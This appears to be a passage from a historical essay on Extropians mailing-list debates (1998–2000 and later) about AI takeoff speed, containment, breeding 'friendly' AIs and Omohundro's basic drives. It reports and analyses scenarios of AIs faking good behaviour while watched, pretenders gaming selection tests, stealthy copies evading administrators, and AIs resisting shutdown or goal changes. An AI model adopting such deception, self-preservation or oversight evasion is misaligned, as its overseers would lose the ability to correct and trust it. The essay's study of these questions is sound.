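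His main evidence was Eurisko, Lenat's program of self-modifying rules of thumb. He thought it came closer than any other existing program to what Brown wanted, since it helped people across many subjects. But it did so by tracking which of its rules worked and improving them, and he wrote that without this self-improvement it "would collapse in a heap".

Yudkowsky took Brown's ban on self-modification to mean that the AI could redesign pieces of code without knowing they were its own, and that a human would then install the changes. He asked how an AI with no view of itself could document those changes well enough for the human to understand them. This is his most practical objection, because a person who approves code without understanding it provides no check on the AI.

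Yudkowsky concluded that there was a fundamental trade-off between usefulness and predictability. Brown wanted a machine that could do what people can't, but that people could still predict well enough to be safe. Leaving out a feature might not help, because the designers would have to find another way to do what it did. Yudkowsky also expected someone to build the full version eventually, especially if the source code of a crippled version was circulating.

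Eurisko shows that one useful program depended on monitoring itself, but not that all useful programs do, or that a program that scores its own rules will develop anything like a will. Yudkowsky himself had pointed out in September that running an optimising compiler on an optimising compiler "doesn't go to infinity", so a program can improve code like its own and remain harmless. It is plausible that more useful machines tend to be more dangerous. But Brown needed only for a machine to be very useful before it became dangerous, and neither man had a way to find out whether that was possible.

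The next day Brown described his idea as a sequence of development steps. A company could begin with a program that writes very limited code, like the "wizards" in Microsoft Access, and extend it into a powerful programmer's tool, whose sales would pay for research. After several years and several major revisions, the program might be good enough for someone to consider turning it into a seed AI. Brown would instead have people decide on each improvement, tell the AI to write it, and add the code themselves. He admitted that this could not go on indefinitely, because someone would eventually make a sentient version by accident. But he expected a decade or so in which anyone with a copy would have a weak form of the AI's advantages, and he thought people would by then be in a good position to judge the danger. He was now defending a delay, whose value would depend on how people used it.

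### Many near-equals

Yudkowsky had ended his reply by asking whether Brown trusted humans more than AIs. He could think of only three people he might trust, himself included, and said he would trust an AI over any of them. Brown answered that he didn't trust any single being with unlimited power. He thought people were more likely to come through the Singularity in decent shape if a large community of roughly equal individuals brought it about, because they would constrain one another.

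This works only if nobody gets far ahead. Brown expected that nobody would, because even a fairly specialised assembler, a device that builds things atom by atom, would have more components than a space shuttle. He argued that nanotechnology would therefore advance in small steps, and no group would lead by much, until someone broke the design bottleneck. A superintelligence is an obvious candidate for breaking it, so his argument applies much better to the years before such a machine exists than to the years after.

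Brown also expected an AI to be more single-minded than a person. People have instincts, desires and a conscious moral system, which often conflict. He wrote that an AI has one goal system and therefore doesn't struggle to do the right thing. Hanson asked how Brown could possibly know this, since AI researchers had already written many programs with conflicting goal systems and an executive module that settled the conflicts, and those approaches might eventually prevail.

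On 11 December Brown restated his claim more carefully. He said a designer could include any number of mechanisms for suggesting goals, but it would make sense to have a single system choose between them and a single mechanism enforce limits on the methods used. He called the result "unified will". He said such an AI could face moral dilemmas but would never knowingly violate its own ethics.

Hanson's executive module does much the same job as Brown's single chooser, so their designs were similar. But Brown reasoned from what a sensible engineer would do, while Hanson reasoned from what engineers had done. If Brown was right, his AI would be more reliable than a person if its ethics were good and more dangerous if they were bad. Pity or disgust may keep a person from acting on a murderous ideology, but an AI with a unified will would have no second system to hold it back.

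### Shaping the smaller powers

Brown had also told the list that people could not simply select a superintelligence's values, as Bostrom proposed. Brown argued that a seed AI would consist of at least several hundred thousand lines of self-modifying code, in which a fixed morality module would eventually break and a flexible one would change unpredictably. The best anyone could do, in Brown's view, was to teach the AI to work out its own rules and hope that those rules included being nice to other sentient beings.

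Hanson replied on 9 December that people could do a little more by creating many different AIs, observing how they treated each other in contained environments, and repeatedly selecting those whose behaviour people considered moral. Once the behaviour seemed stable, people could release the AIs. Unlike Bostrom's plan, this doesn't require a written definition of a good moral system, only people who can recognise good behaviour. However, a capable AI might behave well only while it knew that people were observing it. In 2000, subscribers returned to the idea of breeding friendly AIs.

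Yudkowsky objected that an AI people could safely contain was not the kind they needed to worry about. He added that raising many superintelligences would make it far more likely that at least one went mad. He said he would sooner have three million lines of Asimov's Laws written in COBOL, an old business programming language. Hanson answered that superpowers would evolve from smaller powers. While only the smaller ones existed, people could try to make them moral and hope that their descendants inherited some of that morality. He pointed out that coded laws had the same limitation, since people could put them only into a small power and hope that the larger power it became would not want to remove them. Yudkowsky's own plan had this limitation too, because a seed AI also starts small.

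In addition to inheritance, Hanson relied on evolutionary pressures, which he expected to act on the AIs again after their release. He wrote that the only real reason for confidence in their later behaviour would be an expectation that the world rewarded good behaviour when most other creatures also behaved well. Similarly, a merchant among honest merchants has a reason to deal fairly even if he doesn't value honesty, because he loses future business if he cheats. In such a world, people would not need to know much about an AI's deepest values.

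But the merchant has reason to deal fairly only with those who can take their business elsewhere or take him to court. An AI strong enough to ignore the others would have no such reason. Hanson's test also concerns how AIs treat each other, and AIs could be scrupulous among themselves while treating people as people treat livestock. For the arrangement to protect people, people would have to keep something the AIs wanted, or count as parties under the AIs' own rules. No AI could be allowed to outgrow the rest, which is why the speed of a takeoff mattered so much.

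### The argument over speed in September 1998

Hanson had been questioning sudden takeoffs since that autumn. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists 34 people whom he invited to comment, including I. J. Good and Minsky. Thirteen did so. On 7 September, Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity* that the central issue was timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would admit that our descendants might achieve almost anything in a billion years, while Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up along with the processors that drive it. He objected that growth had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on growth.

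In *Human AI to superhuman*, written the same evening, Yudkowsky (1998) answered Max More, a co-founder of the Extropy Institute, who accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead immediately to superintelligence. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with all human abilities would already be well beyond human, because it would combine them with the speed of a computer program and could redesign its own code. He expected a long bottleneck until the AI understood its own architecture, then a "sharp snap upwards" that would pass the human level without stopping.

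An inefficient first design could make the snap larger. Suppose an early AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain to function. If it then learns to run as efficiently as a brain, its existing abilities need only 1% of the hardware, and it can use the other 99% for new ones. Yudkowsky allowed that an AI with exactly the wrong balance of power and efficiency might stay at the human level for a while, but for ten years at most.

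Hanson asked where these conclusions came from, if not from analogy with other cases of growing intelligence. He argued that humans had been making themselves more capable for a very long time, mostly through their social organisation. Smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but they try the easy, valuable ones first, and he thought these two effects offset each other. He also pointed out that the whole world economy improves together, whereas Yudkowsky imagined one creature improving itself. Growth comes mainly from many small improvements because large, easy ones are very rare, so Hanson asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long stream of large, easy ones.

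Yudkowsky replied that in human history one thing improves another, whereas a seed AI improves itself, which nothing in nature does. He also thought Hanson had misread the record. He saw evolution as long periods of stability broken by leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. He saw AI research as a few great successes among a vast number of failures.

Hanson (1998) answered that if half a dozen insights made up most of AI, someone could write them on a page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good at programming AI as anyone else, which he thought was plainly false. Lenat himself had concluded from Eurisko that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and he had gone on to Cyc, a project to collect enormous numbers of small pieces of knowledge. Hanson also argued that history showed sudden changes in the *rate* of growth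 but not in the *level* reached. The Cro-Magnon population, for example, may have begun to grow faster than those of its predecessors, but it did not rise a hundredfold in a few years.

Yudkowsky responded by writing out the insights behind five AI systems in about a sentence each. He said that the idea behind general relativity could also be stated in two sentences, though understanding them takes years. That example partly supports Hanson's point, because people spend those years learning the smaller insights they need to use the two sentences. On Cyc, Yudkowsky said that Lenat was wrong and that the project had failed all its major goals.

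### Hanson's growth record

Hanson expected the future to be fast by ordinary standards. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which he began during the Vinge discussion and revised until 2000, describes world output over two million years as three modes of steady exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. Hanson estimated that it would double every 6.3 years once industry was fully established. The actual doubling time was then about 15 years, which he explained by saying that the economy was in the middle of a long transition.

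Hanson estimated that farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and that industry will have grown about 144 times as fast as farming. He also estimated that the hunting economy grew about 152 times as fast as the largest animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next era of growth, which Hanson thought might begin within a century. He called the estimate remarkably precise, but it rests on only three ratios, and he conceded that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output.

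Hanson (1998) also argued, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, that growth depends on the supply of investment capital and the demand for it. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience limits growth, because they won't invest unless the return is worth the wait. In a fast mode, the limit is the world's total wealth. Trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half, and a technology would have to raise returns greatly to bring it forward. On 27 September Hanson (1998) added that AIs or uploads (human minds copied into computers) could cause the switch by removing the limit that labour force growth places on economic growth. He called the historical trend the strongest case he had heard for something like a Singularity and gave it "substantial credence".

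Hanson and Yudkowsky both took very rapid change seriously, but they disagreed about whether one machine, starting from little, could produce it alone while everyone else made no progress.

### Returns that compound and returns that fade

Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" had illustrated compounding with computer hardware. In its example, human researchers double computing speed every two years. Once computers do the research, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year, then six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. In one of the selected posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson objected that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of hardware, and that no one would expect twice as many researchers to halve it. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as an illustration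 of positive feedback, not a technical argument for it.

Hanson pressed him for the technical argument. Positive feedback was nothing new, Hanson (1998), in *AI big wins*, pointed out, and its existence did not imply an explosion. Later that day Hanson put Yudkowsky's theory into equations, and Yudkowsky (1998) accepted the translation with a minor reservation. Let *P* be raw computing power, *O* the speed and compactness of the code, and *I* intelligence. If the AI works only on its intelligence, then

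*I*′ = *C*(*P*, *O*, *I*),

where *I*′ is the rate at which intelligence rises. Nobody knew the function *C*, and the dispute was about its shape. If *C* is concave in *I*, each extra unit of intelligence adds less to the rate of improvement than the one before, and growth is slower than exponential. If *C* is convex, each unit adds more, and growth is faster than exponential, though it may remain slow for a long time. Hanson asked why a strongly convex function was the more realistic one.

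Yudkowsky argued that the same trick does not work twice, so a small gain is likely to lead to no further gain, while a large gain lets the AI redesign itself and make another large gain. He therefore expected flat stretches and jumps but no steady progress, and he claimed that this held for any reasonable function. Hanson described two opposing forces. If each successful idea makes the AI 10% better, it can carry out any given idea faster. But it has already used the easiest ideas, so it must test more of the remaining ones before one works, and each takes more effort.

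The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast or a calculation by either man. The first improvement takes one month. Each improvement multiplies the AI's ability and speed by 1.1 but needs *w* times as much work as the one before, so the *n*th takes (*w*/1.1)^(*n*−1) months. The AI reaches about 11 times its original ability after 25 improvements and about 1,000 times after 73.

| Extra work for each further improvement | Time to about 11 times the ability | Time to about 1,000 times the ability |
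|---|---|---|
| None (*w* = 1) | 10 months | 11 months |
| 10% (*w* = 1.1) | 25 months | 73 months |
| 21% (*w* = 1.21) | 98 months | about 875 years |

In the top row, the gains compound so strongly that the AI would pass every level of ability within 11 months. In the middle row, the two forces cancel and growth is exponential. In the bottom row, returns fade and ability rises by the same amount each month, which is the steady progress Yudkowsky thought unrealistic. A modest difference in how fast the problems get harder therefore determines whether there is a hard takeoff or the work takes nine centuries. In 1998 nobody had measured that difference for an AI improving itself, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research came much later.

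The choice of a month for the first improvement is as arbitrary as the 21%. If that improvement took a minute, even the AI with fading returns would reach 1,000 times its original ability in about a week. Yudkowsky made a similar point when he wrote that it would be a remarkable coincidence if a machine's growth looked slow and steady on the human timescale, given how differently computers and brains work. He allowed one exception, that human programmers might be able to work only on changes that happen at their own speed.

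Yudkowsky (1998) also objected to Hanson's picture of a list that gets harder as the AI works through it. He wrote that each jump in intelligence lets the AI draw up a new list. He argued that human society advances at a fairly constant pace because it mixes mediocre minds with the occasional genius, whereas an AI has more or less a single level, like a world where all physicists are Newtons until they all become Einsteins. He compared an AI to a climber whose arms lengthen with every rung, and who either goes all the way up or gets stuck below the first rung out of reach until a human gives a boost. Yudkowsky admitted that Eurisko had behaved like the climber who gets stuck, producing a burst of ideas and then levelling off. Hanson replied that other growing systems also add new ideas to their lists and re-rank the old ones, and that this had rarely produced growth faster than exponential.

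### What each counted as evidence

On 17 September Hanson had listed processes he considered relevant, including the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities, scientific progress and advances in computer hardware. He asked which of them Yudkowsky would accept as analogies, and what evidence could support his theory if he accepted none. "None, of course," Yudkowsky replied, saying that he had designed a seed AI on paper and did not need analogies. He said his theory was advanced enough to disprove other people's forecasts but not to prove his own, and that only people with technical knowledge could follow the valid reasons for his hypothesis. He asked whether anyone could have predicted the Cro-Magnons by extrapolating from the Neanderthals.

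His question exposes a real weakness in Hanson's method, which can't predict a process unlike any in its sample. But Yudkowsky had nothing to check his own method against. Nobody had built the machine he was modelling, and he declared analogies worthless only days after using the Cro-Magnons as evidence himself.

The argument resumed ten years later. In an essay for *IEEE Spectrum* that Econlib (2008) excerpted in June, Hanson again described growth as a contest between two forces. Innovators exhaust the easy ideas, but a larger economy can explore more of them. If a new transition followed the pattern of the last two, growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold and the economy would soon double every week to month. (Dividing the 15-year doubling time he gives by those factors actually yields about three weeks to three months.)

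According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the main exchange took place on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and a live debate followed in New York in June 2011. "Foom" was a nickname for a hard takeoff. In Overcoming Bias' *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson later summarised the claim he was disputing, which was that a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement could become able to take over the world in a weekend by changing its own mental architecture.

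The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. His real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

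Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because he lacked what Yudkowsky called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not improve their brains, the most important part of the loop. Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the arrival of human brains, which did take over the world. Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should build on their successes more than human tool-making teams do.

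Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a small team with better tools would not pull far ahead. It is weaker evidence about a machine that improves its own thinking, because nobody had seen one try. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson would see reason to reconsider if large single innovations greatly improved a system's performance, and in particular if there were evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates. If one change in design had produced human intelligence, an AI project might find another change with a similarly large effect.

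### If growth is slow

A slow takeoff would remove much of the first premise in the argument for danger, that an AGI could quickly become too powerful to stop. People could notice failures while they were still small. Brown's system of approving each improvement would have time to work, and rivals could copy a leader's advances before the lead became decisive. Hanson thought such copying was likely. The form of life that humans belong to seems to have eliminated every other on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less unequal results. He attributed this mainly to how easily information leaked between competitors.

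None of this determines the AIs' values. In 2008 Hanson used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word for a machine's ultimate values and final behaviour, so a single dominant mind could be Friendly if it had the right values. Hanson changed his wording, and Yudkowsky then agreed that the spread of power affects how much, and how soon, people need to worry. Yudkowsky's distinction also applies to Hanson's preferred future, because a thousand evenly matched AIs could keep each other in check even if none of them placed any value on human survival.

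The safety of gradual growth also depends on its speed. The earlier growth modes Hanson described each lasted about eight or nine doublings of the world economy. A new mode with the same number of doublings, one every two weeks, would be over in about four months. Even if no single machine took over, the change might be complete before a parliament could pass a law to address it.

Gradual change among many competitors also does not guarantee that the older ones survive. In Hanson's own account of history, farmers displaced hunters, with whom they competed for land and labour. Farming spread over thousands of years, and no single village outgrew all the others and conquered the world, but most hunters still lost their land.

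## 2000: why would an AI want to be friendly?

In September 2000, subscribers to the Extropians mailing list asked whether an AI would have any reason, good or bad, for what it did to people. The argument grew out of a thread congratulating Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, two founders of the Singularity Institute. The institute was about six weeks old, and its stated mission, according to Timelines Wiki, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. A subscriber who wrote as Zero Powers said he knew why people would want the AI to be friendly, but asked why the AI would want to be.

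### Resentment, friendship and other human habits

In a passage that another subscriber, xgl (2000), quoted on 5 September, Zero Powers said he couldn't see a superior mind caring about people's "puny, little problems", though he had no fear of anything like the Blight, the malignant Power in one of Vinge's novels. When he put himself in the machine's place, he thought he would feel that lesser minds were exploiting him, and would rather be out exploring.

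Yudkowsky replied that this was how Zero Powers would feel, because he was an evolved human. People evolved a sharp sense of being cheated or exploited because it helped their ancestors. A machine without that history would have no such sense unless somebody built it in. Predicting a machine's behaviour from one's own feelings is anthropomorphism, treating something non-human as if it had a human nature.

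Zero Powers thought a sentient machine would ask whether it was fair for ignorant humans to give it orders, and might read Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue. xgl answered that self-interest was also an evolved adaptation, and that a superintelligence might have no special attachment to its "self". Zero Powers also doubted that anyone could engineer a superintelligence without curiosity, or that a curious one would spend its time granting wishes. Yudkowsky said it would seek knowledge to grant wishes better. He thought a mind needed only goals and the ability to model reality, not pleasure.

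Zero Powers (2000) then made the same charge against Yudkowsky, who had written that designers could trust the right AI to recover from their mistakes because it would be their friend. Zero Powers pointed out that friendship and reciprocation are evolved human habits too, and he doubted that anyone could teach an AI friendship without teaching it about enmity. Yudkowsky denied that he expected the AI to reciprocate. He meant that friendly programmers would tell the AI the truth and honestly try to help it understand, and that it needed this help to become a coherent mind. His answer avoids the charge because it relies on good teaching and doesn't assume gratitude, but it makes the outcome depend entirely on the goals that the programmers teach.

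If an argument for expecting a trait is anthropomorphic, that argument fails, but a machine may still acquire the trait for some other reason. Yudkowsky explained to a subscriber named Emlyn that curiosity, for example, helps an AI to learn, which makes it more efficient at manipulating reality and so at being Friendly. On 2 October Zero Powers answered that curiosity would be equally useful to an unfriendly AI, and that he would hope an enemy who learned so much faster than he did was not very curious. Both were right. An AI that did not evolve may well have a trait that helps with almost any goal, but observing that trait reveals very little about what the AI is trying to do.

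### Spare parts

Jon Reeves, who usually read the list without posting, thought the better question was why an AI would want to be *un*friendly. Exterminating or enslaving several billion people would take a lot of time and energy even for a superintelligence, and he saw no motive for doing it. He added that most intelligent beings seem to value diversity.

On 7 September Yudkowsky agreed that there was no motive. The possibility under discussion was that the AI would see no particular difference between people and other matter, and would use them "for spare parts". Yudkowsky said that Reeves was now the one anthropomorphising. He asked how love of diversity, which is a supergoal, would get into an arbitrary piece of source code, but friendliness would be there because the programming team had put it there.

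This argument from indifference, like the Riemann example, doesn't assume that the AI hates people, but it doesn't fully answer Reeves's point about cost. Six billion people weigh something like 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth, and rock, unlike people, won't try to escape. An AI that needed only a moderate amount of matter would do better to start elsewhere. An indifferent AI would kill people if it wanted as much matter as it could get, or if its work destroyed something they need, such as breathable air. Leitl had the second possibility in mind when he predicted, in a message that Molloy (2000) quoted, that all biological life would die "as a side effect of them going about their business".

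People who accept that an AI could be indifferent still ask Reeves's question. A later online post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, is a reply to the suggestion that an indifferent AI might let people live because it had no reason to go out of its way to kill them.

### Obedience for lack of anything better

Yudkowsky had reached a much more optimistic conclusion two days before he wrote about spare parts. On 5 September, he told Zero Powers that if all supergoals are ultimately arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people ask "for lack of anything better to do". He thought arbitrary supergoals were the default scenario. Taken literally, his earlier statement implies that a machine without human values would obey people, while the later one implies that it would kill them.

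The premise that values don't appear by themselves is not enough to support either conclusion. An AI with no goals does nothing, as Yudkowsky himself had said in 1998, so it would neither grant a request nor take the speaker apart. An AI that obeys must already have a goal such as "do what the programmers ask until you find a better aim", and an AI that uses people for parts must have a goal that more matter would help it achieve. Both outcomes can occur together, for example if an AI dismantles the solar system to settle the Riemann Hypothesis because somebody asked it to.

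Yudkowsky's next answer suggests that he had assumed a friendly goal all along. Zero Powers asked whether friendliness was a supergoal, and how anyone could keep an AI focused on it once the AI began to ask existential questions. On 6 September Yudkowsky replied that if there was no objective morality, those questions had no answers. The AI would then keep the programmers' "initial suggestions", because it should drop them only for a superior alternative. Their lack of ultimate justification would not be reason enough to drop them, especially as the programmers would have admitted it from the start. If there was an objective morality, the suggestions would "get junked anyway".

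On this reading, Yudkowsky was consistent, because the makers of the obedient AI gave it friendly suggestions and the makers of the AI that uses people for parts did not. But then his remark about obedience gives no reason to think that an AGI built without special effort would be safe.

Zero Powers wrote on 9 September that if objective morality overrides the suggestions, Yudkowsky was "pretty much conceding" that there was little assurance of a human-friendly AI in the end. Powers was right, and Yudkowsky had said much the same in 1998. Under his current goals, Yudkowsky knew what to do whether or not objective morality existed, and he hoped to give the AI the same equanimity.

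Zero Powers thought that no single morality would suit every being, but that one would work best for each. He thought an AI would ask what was best for its kind of being, and would hardly conclude that it should obey ignorant humans. This argument assumes that an AI would look for what is best for itself, an assumption xgl had already attributed to evolution.

### Molloy's herd

J. R. Molloy thought the problem came from imagining a single machine. Anyone who could make one AI could make millions of copies, Molloy wrote on 5 September, and let them compete to reproduce. The friendliest would breed, and the developers would terminate the rest. After many generations, the AIs would be far more trustworthy than any human by the time they passed the human level. Hanson had suggested something similar in 1998. On 25 September Molloy added that the method would work with any design, because AI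 would go through many stages before reaching the human level and people could discard unfriendly prototypes along the way.

The plan's main attraction is that it needs no theory of what goes on inside an AI. People bred docile dogs long before they knew about genes. Leitl asked Molloy whether a dog had never bitten him. He also asked how anyone would supervise a billion AIs and certify that they would be harmless in all possible situations, and said he had no idea himself. The breeder can't honestly stage the most important situation, in which the AI really is stronger than its keepers.

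By late September Molloy wanted the friendly AIs to do some of the culling. Samantha Atkins (2000), another subscriber, remarked sarcastically that this would teach AIs to decide which other minds were faulty and should die, a lesson they might then apply to people.

A more basic difficulty is that a breeder selects for friendly behaviour and can't see the goals behind it. In another message, Molloy proposed replicating the AIs that "work hard at gaining your favor". An AI may do this because it values people, or because it values being copied and has worked out that winning favour gets it copied.

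Suppose a breeder starts with 1,000 AIs. Of these, 100 value people, 100 are pretenders that want only to be copied and behave well for that reason, and 800 misbehave. Removing every AI that misbehaves leaves equal numbers of the other two kinds. Further rounds change nothing, because both kinds pass every time. If the pretenders are better at pleasing the breeder and leave 10% more copies in each generation, they make up about 92% of the population after 25 generations. If instead the breeder catches one in ten pretenders each round, they make up only about 7% after 25 rounds. So breeding can work if the tests detect pretence, but otherwise more breeding may make the result worse.

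Molloy's best reply would be to start culling early. A primitive AI can't pretend, because it doesn't know there is a breeder to fool, so culling at that stage would at least shape its real dispositions. But those may not be the ones the breeder intended. Human evolution is a discouraging precedent, as *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) shows in another context. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Selection for reproduction instead gave people a desire for sex and an attachment to children, which used to be enough to make them reproduce. Similarly, an AI bred to please its examiners might end up wanting something that merely coincided with pleasing them during the tests.

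Goertzel expected this kind of deception among Webminds, the AIs his company was designing. In a draft chapter that Leitl (2000) quoted on 4 October, Goertzel suggested that compassionate Webminds should refuse to deal with selfish ones. But he thought Webminds would learn how others detected selfishness and then fool them, as people do with false expressions and tones of voice.

A breeder also has to decide what counts as friendly. When Andrew Lias asked what the word meant, Molloy answered that everyone had their own idea. Molloy had told Leitl that the perfect robot would be friendly to its owner and unfriendly to others, like a guard dog. If many owners bred for that, they would produce many AIs with opposing loyalties.

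Molloy did not much mind if the plan failed. On 8 September he told Leitl that the extinction of all life would be "worth it" if it guaranteed the emergence of something wonderful enough to cause that extinction only as a side effect.

### Leitl's case for pessimism

Leitl agreed with Molloy that people would probably breed useful AI rather than write it. He thought the only promising routes to a robust AI were to reproduce the brain's development in a machine or to use evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants of a program, keep the best and vary those again. But he argued that an AI had to be unpredictable to be useful, since a simple algorithm could do the work of a predictable one. He also thought people could not contain what they could not predict. Once many copies had been in use for long enough, he believed, some would show a hidden malignant tendency or mutate into something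 dangerous.

An unpredictable AI is not necessarily uncontainable. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can safely predict that the grandmaster will win and will stay at the board. A developer might likewise know the limits of an AI's behaviour without foreseeing its decisions. Leitl doubted whether anyone could establish such limits for a program that nobody had designed and that was more intelligent than its examiners, and nobody in the thread offered a method.

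In his reply to Molloy on 6 September, Leitl wrote that cooperation emerges when agents meet repeatedly, can recognise each other and measurably benefit from their dealings. He argued that a superintelligence would no more benefit from people than people benefit from an ant colony under a tree three streets away. "So, we're either hostile, or insignificant," he concluded. Molloy objected that clever poor people work for stupid rich ones all the time. Leitl asked whether Molloy worked for rabbits or daisies, and what people could give a superhuman AI that it couldn't get for itself.

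It is hard to say why an AI far above the human level would want to be friendly. A less advanced one would have plenty to gain from people, who own the computers and power stations and run the courts. Leitl expected this less advanced stage to be short. In the message that Molloy quoted on 8 September, Leitl asked what would happen if a seed AI took five minutes to become a god.

### Does selection need a goal?

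On 27 September Leitl wrote that the first AI to take off in the network would spread mutated copies of itself everywhere, like a computer worm. Because copying a program is much faster than adding computers, the copies would immediately run short of room, and the less fit would perish. Two days later he said his forecasts rested on two assumptions, that physics limits computation and that evolution persists wherever things copy themselves imperfectly with limited resources.

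Nobody would choose the survivors' values under these conditions. Goertzel had written that the "fitness" of AIs on the internet would mean being useful to people. Leitl replied on 4 October that they would typically face system administrators hunting them and removing their hardware, which would favour stealth, cunning and efficient use of computing power. This selection pressure is as much a problem for AIs designed to be friendly as for those bred to be, because a copy that loses its concern for people has more resources left for copying itself.

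Molloy asked, "Now who's anthropomorphizing?" Leitl answered, in a passage Molloy quoted, that he had been thinking of a Petri dish. This is a good defence, because selection works on bacteria even though they have no human nature.

Yudkowsky had a better objection. Leitl had also claimed that only one AI would count, the first to enter a loop of self-enhancement. That AI would eliminate all its rivals and only then "radiate", or branch into many different kinds. On 27 September Yudkowsky asked what supergoal would make branching a good subgoal. He argued that branching would not help an AI be friendly, survive, be happy or maximise anything in the universe. A superintelligence would branch only if it had an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at the expense of its own welfare.

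Leitl replied on 2 October that anything that must copy itself imperfectly with limited resources is subject to selection, whatever its goals. To escape selection, a superintelligence would have to remain a single entity and stop growing at a certain size, or send out clones so brittle that mutation could never make them malign. He thought this required many complex assumptions.

Yudkowsky and Leitl had argued about this in late 1998, when Yudkowsky listed the assumptions each was making. His own was that superintelligences don't compete because their goals converge on objective values. He also considered whether random errors in a very large system would eventually produce a voracious subprogram. He answered that the complexity of such accidental attackers grows only with the logarithm of computing power, and so does the defence needed against them. By 2000 he no longer relied on objective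 morality in his reply to Leitl. He assumed only that a mind in control of its own copying does only what at least one of its goals favours.

Yudkowsky was asking what a superintelligence would choose, and Leitl what would happen regardless of that choice. But the choice matters if the AI controls how it copies itself. A program can make random errors extremely rare by comparing each copy with the original before running it. An AI that has already eliminated its rivals is in the best position to do this, so the branching in Leitl's own scenario is hard to explain.

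Selection is more plausible if the AI keeps rewriting itself, because even if it chooses every change, it may not foresee all the effects. Leitl warned that Darwin would then try to come in "through every back door". Selection is more plausible still if many developers release many different AIs, because the AIs would then vary even without copying errors. On 5 October Leitl claimed that only an effectively omniscient, omnipresent and omnipotent being could escape selection for good. That seems too strong. A human body keeps trillions of cells from competing with each other for decades without any such powers, though cancer shows that it sometimes fails.

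Bostrom examined the worry in a 2004 academic paper. He accepted that evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent things, but asked whether any of them would be valuable. In one scenario, uploads compete by outsourcing arithmetic, then language, then even their decisions to specialised modules, until no conscious being remains. In another, the fittest minds work without pause and have no use for humour, love or play. He did not predict either outcome, and saw no strong reason to think that selection would or would not push that way. If it did, he argued, only a "singleton", a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the top, could prevent disaster in the long run. He took the evolutionary pressure Leitl described seriously but, like Yudkowsky, believed that one power in control could stop it.

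### What Leitl wanted done

Leitl wanted governments to treat programs that evolve machine code as dangerous. Researchers would work in secure, permanently offline buildings, where data could enter but never leave, and would destroy old hard drives with thermite. He meant these rules to contain infectious code rather than a full AI, and hoped they would give people more time. He did not consider the Singularity Institute a serious threat, because it had few resources and had renounced evolutionary algorithms. But he also wrote that if someone was about to build a superhuman AI before people were ready, in defiance of a universal moratorium, he would "nuke him without a second thought".

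Hal Finney responded on 2 October. He wrote that Leitl, to conclude that an evolved AI would lead to the death of humanity, had to assume that the method would produce an AI, that the AI would improve itself without hitting a bottleneck, that it would want to wipe out humans, and that it would succeed. Finney added a fifth assumption, that humanity's death would be bad, suggesting that a far more aware successor might not be an entirely evil outcome. He especially doubted that the AI would avoid a bottleneck, because the complexity of a mind might grow faster than its intelligence. He also wrote that the AI might find people useful and that superior intelligence had not always prevailed in history or evolution.

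Finney's third assumption is stronger than Leitl needed, because an AI that is indifferent to people, or competing with them for resources, can wipe them out without wanting to. The other doubts are reasonable. They are a strong argument against a nuclear strike based on a forecast, but a much weaker one against offline laboratories, which cost little enough to be worth having even if the danger is fairly unlikely.

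### Omohundro's basic drives

Yudkowsky's explanation of curiosity suggested that other traits might also be useful for almost any goal. In "The Basic AI Drives", a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro turned this idea into a general argument. He opened with a chess-playing robot, arguing that without special precautions a sufficiently advanced one would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

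Omohundro starts with a system that has a goal, predicts what its actions will lead to and chooses the ones that best serve the goal. If the goal is to win at chess, more computing power improves its play, so it has a reason to acquire computers. It can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to protect itself. If someone gives it a different goal, it will win fewer games, so it has a reason to prevent that too. It has similar reasons to improve itself. The argument barely depends on chess, and Omohundro concluded that systems with very different goals would share these tendencies. He called them "drives" and defined them as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

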